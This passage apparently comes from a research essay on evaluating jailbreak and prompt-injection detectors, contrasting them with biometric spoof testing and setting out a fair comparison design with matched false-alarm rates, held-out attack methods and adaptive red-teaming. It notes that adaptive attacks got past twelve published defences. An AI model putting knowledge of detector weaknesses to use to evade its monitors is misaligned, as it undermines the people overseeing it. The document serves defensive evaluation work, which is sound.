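|---|---|---|
| Standard error rates | Yes, for spoofs and morphs | No specific standard apparent |
| Independent ranking of detectors on private data | Yes, by NIST | None apparent |
| Unfamiliar attack methods | In NIST's tests and some studies | In some studies |
| Attackers who adapt to the detector | Not in NIST's tests | In some studies, contests and red-teaming |

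Language-model research has stronger evidence on adaptive attackers than biometric research does. NIST tested spoof detectors on archived images, so nobody could change an attack after seeing a detector's response. *When Benchmarks Lie* cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### What a fair comparison needs

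A fair test would train three detectors on the same labelled prompts: a probe on the protected model's hidden states, a classifier on that model's output probabilities, and a fine-tuned text classifier. A word-count filter would show how well a detector can do using vocabulary alone. A probe on another model of similar size would show whether reading the protected model's own features matters.

The test prompts should include harmful requests with and without a jailbreak wrapper, and harmless requests in the same wrappers. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising the wrapper. Several people should label each request, and the researchers should report results separately for requests on which the labellers disagree. There should be a separate label for whether the model complied.

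Researchers should set all the detectors to the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless prompts. David and Fomin already compare every malicious dataset with one shared harmless pool. They also cite earlier work in which, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe caught 43% of its targets and the best language-model monitor caught about 55%. Researchers should choose thresholds on separate data and check the actual false-alarm rate in the test.

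Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a large pool of harmless prompts. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 3,000 harmless prompts produces three false alarms on average and has about a 5% chance of producing none. With 100,000 prompts, the expected number is 100, with a standard error of about 10. Ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that resemble attacks need separate false-alarm figures.

The researchers should hold out whole datasets and whole attack methods, and publish the result for each method, because a detector can have a good average and still fail completely on one method. *When Benchmarks Lie* cautions that even a small drop in performance on held-out datasets doesn't show that a detector can withstand adaptive attackers. Red-teamers should therefore have the same amount of time and information when attacking each detector.

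The results should also show which attacks each detector catches, since a probe that misses the same attacks as the text classifier adds nothing. Two detectors can raise more false alarms than one, so the combination has to meet the same false-alarm limit as either detector alone.

Anthropic's January 2026 comparison of a probe with fine-tuned text classifiers came close to this design, but the probe was built on a larger model than either classifier, and the comparison included no attacks designed to evade the probe. Building both detectors from the same model and having red-teamers attack each one separately would fix both problems.
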